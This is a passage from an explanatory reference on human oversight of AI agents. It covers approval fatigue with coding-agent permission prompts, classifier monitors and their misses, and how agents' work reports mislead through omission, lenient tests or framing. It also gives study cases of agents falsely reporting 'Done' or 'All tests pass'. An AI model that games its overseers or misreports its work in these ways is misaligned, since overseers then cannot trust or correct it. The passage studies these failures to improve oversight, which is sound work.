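The average of 27 points may also be too high. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analyzed a larger collection of studies on changing how choices are presented, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the average effect fell from 0.58 standard deviations to 0.12 or 0.23, depending on the method, and the evidence was inconclusive about whether any average effect remained. That category covers more than defaults, and Jachimowicz and colleagues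 found no sign that missing studies had inflated their own estimate. Still, the 27-point average is not a safe estimate of how much a preselected box will shift decisions in a new setting.

A trial in professional software found a much smaller effect. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) changed the number of tablets already filled in when a clinician opened a new opioid prescription. At a randomly chosen half of 36 primary care and emergency sites, they changed it from the usual 30 or blank to 10, but clinicians could still type any number. The trial covered 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients.

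The share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the sites with the new default than at the others, and the average prescription shrank by 2.1 tablets. The effect lasted through the following 18 months. The hospital system wanted smaller prescriptions, and patients did not make more visits to doctors or hospitals afterwards. But if someone had entered a larger default, prescriptions would presumably have grown with as little notice.

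Another hospital study, *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, examined the effect of removing a default instead of lowering it. The software had previously filled in a quantity of 20. When clinicians had to enter the quantity themselves, they prescribed 15% fewer tablets of one common opioid per prescription. Some of that drop might have happened anyway. In the trial by Bachhuber and colleagues, small prescriptions rose from 28% to 36% of the total even at the sites where nothing changed, so a comparison group is important for judging the effect of a default.

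Time pressure seems to strengthen the effect of defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments in which a preselected option had an advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. An overseer working through a long queue also has to decide quickly.

With AI systems, the preselected answer is often the system's own output. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI assistant, the assistant's suggestions appeared automatically in participants' text. Some participants did not feel they were choosing whether to include the suggestions, and they kept sentences they only loosely agreed with. One participant described the suggestions as "more like a default".

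The experiment with emissions figures tested whether people reject fewer of an AI's answers when rejecting takes more work. All participants judged whether the AI's figure was correct. Half could reject it with a click, while the other half also had to type in the right value. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the other group. That gap disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between the participants in each group.

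The extra work therefore made people more willing to accept but did not change how well they told correct from incorrect. Overall accuracy again did not show this change. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help, but it was only 75 pence, and spotting some of the errors required knowledge of accounting rules.

### Approval prompts

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. The prompt shows the command, and at first most people presumably read it. The command turns out to be harmless, and the next prompt looks much like the last. After enough repetitions, the user clicks to approve as soon as the box appears, regardless of what it contains. Software developers call this approval fatigue. One of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described the same change after seeing a system succeed repeatedly: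 "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The largest published set of figures on how people handle approval prompts comes from Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In August 2026 the company announced that it would stop asking most individual users and small teams to approve each action. In the new "auto mode", a classifier (a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead.

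Users approved 97% of Claude's requests for single permissions, but they rejected 39% of the plans it presented for whole tasks. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all checks off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no consequences, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

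| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed the same throughout.

This decline is consistent with repetition wearing down attention, but repetition would explain only a small part of the failure. Even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work. Others may not have understood the command or seen a reason to care about it. The decline could also partly reflect which testers remained late in a session, because those who click through prompts quickly reach the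 fiftieth sooner than those who read them. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in the early and late groups.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and any deleted database would have been in a test environment. A developer whose employer's customer records are at stake might read more carefully. On the other hand, the swapped-in commands were clearly dangerous, and harmful commands in real use often aren't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that did not reveal what the command would do. Even a perfectly attentive reader could approve the paper's example, a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorizes whatever the file contains.

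Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports in the same announcement that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. It also chose the task, the commands and the comparison. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and human review would still look poor if the true catch rate were well above 13.6%. But the 75-percentage-point gap was measured on commands Anthropic selected and testers with nothing at stake, and it could be much smaller with other commands and testers.

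The company also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

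### What a high approval rate shows

An approval rate of 97% could come from people who approve prompts without reading them, or equally from careful people using a well-behaved agent. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 prompts ask for something harmful. A careful reviewer refuses all ten, and also refuses 290 harmless requests because they would prefer the agent to do something else. A careless reviewer refuses 300 harmless requests for the same reason and approves all ten harmful ones. Both reviewers approve 97% of the prompts. When harmful requests are this rare, the approval rate is almost no guide to how many of them people catch. Only a test with known bad items, like the swapped-in command, can measure that.

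The contrast with plans is somewhat more informative, because it suggests that the same users will object when they have a reason to. But a plan involves many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one, while a request to list the files in a folder gives the user nothing comparable to revise. People could therefore read both with equal care and still reject plans 13 times as often.

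The 97% approval rate does mean that the prompts are inefficient. Users approve about 32 requests for every one they refuse, so nearly all the interruptions change nothing, even when the reviewer is conscientious. This gives people a reason to turn the prompts off.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they put less effort into comments. Their approval of code from human contributors fell over the same period, and the agents' submissions did not get smaller. These changes could reflect a growing habit of approving the agents' code, or reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the code was better than they first thought. Yu and colleagues consider habit under a growing workload the more likely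 explanation, but nobody can be sure without knowing which approvals were mistakes.

Agent developers may make the problem worse if they treat past approvals as a record of what users want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how much time they had and where the agent was running, so approval in one situation did not reliably predict approval in another. The paper advises against reading repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would stop asking permission for actions the user had approved without reading the requests.

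### Fewer prompts, automated checks and the overseer's skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that failures like these result from how developers build agents. An agent asks for approval when its process requires it, and the person who answers has to keep track of the plan, what the agent has already done and what the next command might break. Few people can do this for hours, so most fall back on quick judgments, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says.

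Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that the damage lasts: "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who only approves an agent's work gets too little practice to keep the skills needed to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers count approvals as evidence of success, training may favor agents that are good at getting approved.

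The evidence that overseers get worse within a session is stronger than the evidence that they suffer a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's testers did get worse within a session, but that is tiredness or habit, and a night's sleep might reverse it. To detect a lasting loss, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and test them without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of lasting loss mainly on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early findings such as weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their argument is plausible, and the fall in endoscopists' unaided detection rates is consistent with it, but no study they cite directly measures lasting skill loss in people who oversee agents.

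They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while it runs. Users do show some sign of adapting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's data, that experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. These users seem to be replacing approval of each step with general monitoring. The higher rate of interruption does not show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

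A common proposal for reducing fatigue is to show people fewer, more carefully chosen prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget and finds, in a model of a reviewer who tires, that asking about everything can be less safe than asking less often. Anthropic's figures can illustrate why. Suppose a reviewer who faces every request catches 5% of the harmful ones, and a fresh reviewer catches 17%. A filter that passes on only the riskiest requests, including 90% of the harmful ones, would triple the share caught to 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%. But 15% is still poor, so showing fewer prompts won't be enough unless people also read the remaining ones much better than Anthropic's testers did.

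Letting users set the rules in advance doesn't reliably help either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own policies about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less of the agent's overreach than either other method. Perhaps people find it hard to foresee what they will object to later in the day.

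Automated checks have the best results so far, partly because they can be kept from seeing the agent's arguments for its own actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into approving something, for instance by writing that the user had already agreed to it. The classifier did worse when Anthropic restored the agent's messages and the results of its commands, all of which a human reviewer normally sees.

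The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports in the same article that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. After the August results, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

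The 13.6% catch rate casts doubt on that advice, unless careful review of a few important actions is very different from clicking through a stream of trivial ones. It may well be, but the experiment didn't test it. The table above shows that routine approval adds little as a second layer. Testers blocked six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

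Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks, along with firm limits on what an agent may do without approval and prompts that group related actions so that a person can judge them together. Anthropic counts it as a gain that the user no longer has to watch the agent, but Mitchell and colleagues worry about how well that user will be able to decide when an action does need human judgment. They therefore also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI. These measures take time, which most users of agents are trying to save.

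In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a response to the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier let through, and wants more independent confirmation that it can resist attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If an agent cannot reach the production database, for example, nobody has to approve its commands to protect that database.

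## Summaries and reports of completed work

When an agent finishes its work, the overseer usually gets a work report, the agent's own account of what it did and what it established. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with automatic logs from thousands of sessions in which developers used coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9% of the session's actions.

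A report that covered everything would be as long as the log, so leaving things out is part of its purpose. But if an agent leaves out failures more often than successes, a reader can form a false belief even though every sentence is true.

### How true statements can mislead

Suppose an agent has changed a program, and the change is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each automated check passes with probability 0.9 if the change is sound and 0.6 if it isn't. The agent runs ten independent checks. Seven pass and three fail, but the agent reports only the passes.

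The odds that the change is sound start at 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies those odds by the probability of that result if the change is sound, divided by its probability if the change is unsound. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

| Evidence the reader uses | Odds that the change is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
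| Seven passes | 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1 to 1 | 94% |
| Seven passes and three failures | 17.1 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.27 to 1 | 21% |

A sound change would pass about nine checks out of ten and an unsound one about six, so this change, which passed seven, is probably unsound. But a reader who thinks the seven passes are all the evidence becomes 94% confident that it is sound. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass here, so mentioning just two of the three failures would have lowered that confidence to 52%.

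Writing "seven of ten checks passed" would have prevented the mistake, because a reader who knows the total can work out how many failed. Without the total, seven passes may not be evidence that the change is sound. Suppose the agent keeps running new checks until seven have passed, then writes its report. It would need about eight checks for a sound change and about twelve for an unsound one, but the two reports would be identical, so the reader's confidence that the change is sound should stay at 50%.

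Checks that share a blind spot cause a similar problem even when the report is complete. If the seven passes came from near-copies of one check, together they raise confidence only to 60%, the same as a single pass.

### When the overseer knows that reports are selective

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes naive readers, who ignore that an algorithm selected what they see, from sophisticated readers, who account for the selection rule. The reader who reached 94% was naive. A sophisticated reader would avoid that mistake, but a sender who wants approval can still influence them.

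*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrated this with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome. The judge knows all this, knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

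The same numbers work for an overseer. Suppose that 30% of changes are sound and the overseer approves any change that is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no report, the overseer rejects everything. With a report that always reveals the truth, the overseer approves the 30% that are sound. The sender can do better by giving a favorable report to every sound change and also to a share *x* of the unsound ones. After a favorable report, the probability that the change is sound is

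0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The overseer approves as long as this is at least 0.5, so 0.7*x* can be at most 0.3 and *x* at most 3/7. At that maximum, out of 100 changes, the sender gives favorable reports to all 30 sound ones and to 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Each favorable report leaves the overseer exactly undecided, which is enough for approval, so the overseer approves all 60.

The overseer starts with a belief of 30%, and their beliefs after reading must still average 30% across all the reports. They approve only when their belief is at least 50%, so no reporting rule can get more than 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the reports approved.

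The reports also don't increase the number of correct decisions this overseer makes. Rejecting all 100 changes unread would have been right 70 times. Following the reports is also right 70 times, because the overseer approves 30 good changes that they would otherwise have rejected, but also 30 bad ones. If the overseer demanded 90% confidence, the sender could win approval for at most a third of changes (0.3/0.9), and the number of bad changes approved would fall from 30 to about 3 in every 100.

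The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The overseer knows how many changes are sound, knows the reporting rule, and applies Bayes' rule correctly.
- The sender wants approval whether or not the change is sound.
- The sender fixes the rule in advance and cannot hide or distort a result after seeing it.
- The overseer approves when exactly undecided. This one matters little, because a sender who gave favorable reports to slightly fewer unsound changes would still win nearly 60% approval.

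Under the third assumption, an agent can persuade without hiding anything. It could get the same result by running a single lenient test, which all sound changes and three in seven unsound changes pass, and honestly reporting the outcome every time. So requiring agents to disclose all their test results would fix the problem in the first example but not in this one.

*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) drops the requirement to disclose, so the sender sees the outcome and then decides whether to reveal it. The same distribution of beliefs can still arise if the receiver responds to silence with the action the sender likes least. An overseer who rejects any work that comes without test results can therefore get the results disclosed, but can't stop the sender from picking a lenient test.

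*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies the persuasion model to an AI system that has more information than its user and different goals. It also assumes that the user knows the reporting rule, but few overseers know how often a particular agent reports success on work that has failed. Developers can estimate the rule for a fixed version of a model by running it on thousands of tasks with known outcomes, which makes the model in some ways closer to the theory's sender than a human prosecutor is. An overseer with those estimates could at least discount a favorable report by the right amount.

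### Framing in AI summaries

A summary can also include every important fact and still change the reader's impression through its wording, which researchers call framing. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in four language models' summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model labeled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases.

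The four models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Phi-3-mini, were small or old even then. On the reviews, Phi-3-mini changed the label 34.5% of the time and the others about 15%. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. No more than 4% of any model's summaries turned praise into criticism or the reverse. Some of the changes may be errors by the labeling model, because mislabeling either text can look like a change in framing.

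An updated study by Alessa et al. (2025), *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covered five model families and put the figure at 26.42%. It also found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes this to positive framing in the summaries. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier version of the study, in which the most common change to product reviews was from positive to neutral. The difference may come from the models or the reviews used in the purchase experiment.

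*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, with a design that separates omission from wording. Each of 160 scenarios gave the model six facts, three for a decision and three against it. The model wrote one neutral summary and one in the role of someone whose institution wanted a particular outcome, such as higher enrollment.

The models included almost all the unfavorable facts, 99.6% in the neutral summaries and 98.5% when they had a goal. But when they had a goal, they tended to put favorable facts earlier. Among all pairs of one favorable and one unfavorable fact, the share with the favorable fact first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The models also worded facts more favorably. For example, a model might describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". A judge model scored the presentation of each fact as +1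 if it favored the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.20, equivalent to one fact in five moving from neutral to favorable wording.

A check only for missing facts would have found almost nothing wrong with the summaries. The effect was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero in legal ones for most models, so the tilt is not inevitable. However, Giannouris and colleagues gave the models the goal, so their results don't show how far a model tilts a summary without being asked to promote anything. The results also describe only the text, not how readers interpreted it.

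People who write summaries frame them too. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) analyzed 15,499 summaries that 27 models had written of BBC news articles and compared them with human-written ones. In one example, the human writer stated which kinds of meat South African sellers had passed off as burgers and sausages, while the model wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". About 53% of the human summaries of political news and 31% of those on health and science contained some framing. The rates were often higher for larger models and lower for smaller ones, partly because the smaller models' summaries were too poor to convey any particular view. Three AI models did most of the labeling, and Pastorino and Moosavi adjusted the results using 320 expert-labeled summaries. The boundary between framed and neutral text is blurry, so the comparison with human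 writers is more informative than the percentages.

### An experiment with one-sided search summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how a selective summary affects readers when the omitted material is on the same page. They preregistered their main hypotheses and recruited 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. For most participants, the page also included a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 saw the same results without a summary.

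The summaries drew only on the results, so they added no information. Participants then used six-point scales to rate the product or practice, their own intentions and their support for restricting it.

| Shift toward the summary's side, compared with no summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to use or consume | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
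| View of the policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The shifts in attitude were modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and somewhat larger when the summary was at the top of the page. The summaries of harms seem to have had more effect on intentions and policy views, but the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

The control group had all the same information, so a reader who weighed the twelve results evenly would have reached the same opinion with or without the summary. The summary may have mattered because it repeated some points, or because people read it in place of the results. Participants spent about the same amount of time on the page in every group, although those with a summary had more to read. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that attention was similar across groups, but it could also mean that people with a summary spent less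 time on the results.

Some of the health claims on the pages were false, and the researchers later told the participants who had seen them. The control group saw the same claims, so the comparison is unaffected, but the experiment tested selective emphasis, not statements that were all true. Participants also couldn't click on the results, had no decision to make and answered immediately. An overseer with a duty to check might read more of the page. But the evidence that a coding agent's report leaves out is usually in a log that the overseer has to open separately.

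### What coding agents get wrong in their reports

Many work reports contain false statements, unlike reports that are only selective. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. Objections became less common over time, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The researchers could count only the misreports that developers noticed and complained about.

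Yang and colleagues, whose case of the missing database tables opened this reference, started from Tang's collection. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 of these claims with the record of the agent's actions and sorted the claims into four categories.

| Category | Share of disputed claims | Example |
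|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending the finished work to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Reporting 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Blaming one audio component for a silence that no test had traced to it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Calling a new release "healthy" on the strength of a check on the old one |

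The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.

The "Done" case involved a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review with a description. An outside contributor's pull request conflicted with newer code in the project. The agent merged the two, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request was linked to. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent had done real work, but its claim that the work completed the task was false.

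Yang and colleagues divide overstated success further. In 110 claims, the agent reported something as complete when part of it was missing. In 71, the code didn't work under a condition that the agent had said it would handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plug-in using a stand-in for the program that the plug-in was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in should start normally. The plug-in hung on the user's next attempt. As with the lenient test in the persuasion model, the agent reported a real result from a test that faulty work could also pass.

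The 69.3% figure describes claims that users challenged, so the rate may be lower among unfaithful claims in general. People find out that a feature doesn't work when they try to use it, but they are much less likely to recount the items on a to-do list.

Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports against the records that preceded each one and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, so some of these claims may have been true. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't run a test. They also left out claims that the records couldn't settle, which may make the figure too low. All the sessions came from developers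 who had agreed to share their logs from public projects, and companies' private work may differ.

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though a few cases took far longer. These figures cover only problems that users caught.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same source of sessions and found similar examples. One agent reported "All tests pass" although its log showed only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some configuration files. They also found that when an agent had followed its stated plan, its report tended to match its actions. When it had abandoned the plan, the sequence of steps in its report tended to look more like the plan than like what it had done. This measurement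 is crude, because it sorts every step into one of six broad types and most reports have only a few claims to compare. But it suggests that when an agent departs from a plan its overseer approved, its report may still make it seem that the agent followed the plan.

None of this shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that a model may have learned to write coherent stories, or may use the plan as an outline for its summary. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward responses that sound complete.

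### A detector for unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a program that uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to check reports. It receives a report and the record of the work that came before it, but not the user's later reactions. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record using the categories above as a guide, and returns a verdict with the relevant evidence.

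For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 combines misses and false alarms into one score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector did better on every measure. But the two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the categories. The researchers used their own labels as the correct answers, and a language model could share some of their mistakes.

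FaithDetector raised some of the false alarms because it was too strict. One report included the claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked whether the file existed.

An automated checker can also be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether the logs supported claims that simple text matching couldn't settle. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. FaithDetector's results suggest that a stronger model and procedure can do much better, although the two studies tested different claims.

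A more basic limitation is that FaithDetector checks only the claims a report makes. In the report that lists seven passing checks and omits three failures, all seven statements are true, so a claim-by-claim check has nothing to flag unless the agent adds that the change is sound. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. They propose that, for each claim of success, a report should state which version the agent checked and under what conditions, which record supports the claim, and what the agent has not verified. They have not tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions.

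### Mismatched descriptions of pull requests

A much larger study appears to show that misleading descriptions are rare. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects and found that 406, or 1.7%, had descriptions that badly mismatched the code.

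They scored each description from 0 to 1 with a formula:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type.

The scope part measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. The file-type part measures whether the change touches the kinds of files the description mentions, so a description that mentions tests loses points if no test file changed. The task-type part measures whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a bad mismatch. In a separate manual analysis of 432 partly or fully mismatched descriptions, the most common problem (45.4%) was describing changes that the code didn't contain.

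The gap between 1.7% and 37.24% comes mostly from what the two studies counted. Yang's 37.24% includes any report with at least one unsupported claim. Gong and colleagues counted only descriptions that were clearly wrong as a whole, and treated partial mismatches as matches. Their score also doesn't measure whether the code works. If an agent says it fixed a login error and added a test, its description can score well because the change includes a plausible file and a test file, even if the error is still there. Yet claims like that made up most of the disputed claims in Yang's taxonomy.

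Errors in the score explain little of the gap. In a sample of 600 hand-labeled pull requests, 74% of those the score flagged were real mismatches, and the score caught 55% of all real mismatches. Adjusting for both kinds of error would raise 1.7% to roughly 2.4%. The two studies also covered different agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests, while most of the sessions Yang and colleagues used came from Claude Code.

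Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that reviewers notice misleading descriptions, because the mismatch score picks out mismatches that are easy to see, such as a description of test changes in a pull request with no test files. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to look for leftover phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers can reject an empty or unfinished submission without comparing its description with the code.

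GitHub Copilot accounts for much of the difference in acceptance rates. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Excluding Copilot's pull requests, maintainers accepted 62% of the mismatched ones and about 82% of the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. The link between mismatch and rejection remained when Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They didn't adjust for code quality, and an agent that writes a bad description may well have written bad code too.

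The mismatched pull requests also received fewer reviews and fewer comments than the others (0.37 comments on average, versus 0.64). The differences are small, but they are more consistent with reviewers dismissing these pull requests quickly than with inspecting them closely. Any subtle mismatches that the score did not detect are in the comparison group, where maintainers accepted 80% of pull requests. The acceptance rates could be exactly the same even if reviewers had overlooked every one of those mismatches.

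## Displays of confidence

Overseers rarely have time to check everything an AI system produces, so they must choose what to check. Many systems display how confident they are in each answer, either as a number or in words such as "I'm not sure", and overseers can use this to choose. Accurate displays help them look where errors are most likely, but inflated confidence makes them less likely to check answers that are wrong.

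### Where the confidence comes from

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, distinguish three ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. For an open question, they can give the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". The probability of the answer's exact wording is a poor guide to correctness. If a model is equally likely to write "car" or "automobile", each gets a probability of at most one half, even if both are right.

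Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) notes that this has tended to be less accurate than reading the probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time rarely expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the models were prompted to include their confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong on average.

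Words express confidence less exactly than numbers, although people broadly agree on which phrases are more confident. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 phrases expressing uncertainty, and on average they gave higher numbers to the more confident phrases. A displayed "90%" seems more precise, but users can't tell from it which method produced the number.

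### Measuring calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers shown at 80% are right. The usual measure of mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* answers into bins by displayed confidence. For each bin, they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers *n*:

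ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 items and rechecks only those shown below 80% confidence.

| Confidence shown | Items | Actually right | Errors implied by the display | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 75% | 60 | 150 |
| 70% | 400 | 70% | 120 | 120 |

The reviewer skips the 600 items shown at 90%, expecting to miss 60 errors, but misses 150. Even if they catch every error in the other 400 items, more than half of the 270 errors get through. The reviewer applied a sensible rule correctly. If the display had shown the correct figure of 75%, they would have rechecked all 600 items under the same rule.

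The ECE here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09, which may not look alarming. It would also be 0.09 if the display had shown the 600 items at 60%, because ECE measures the size of the gap but not its direction. The reviewer would then have rechecked everything, which wastes time but leaves no error unchecked. If the display had shown them at 81%, the ECE would be only 0.036, but the reviewer would still have missed all 150 errors. An organization with a recheck threshold therefore needs to know how accurate the items just above it are, which an average over all items can hide.

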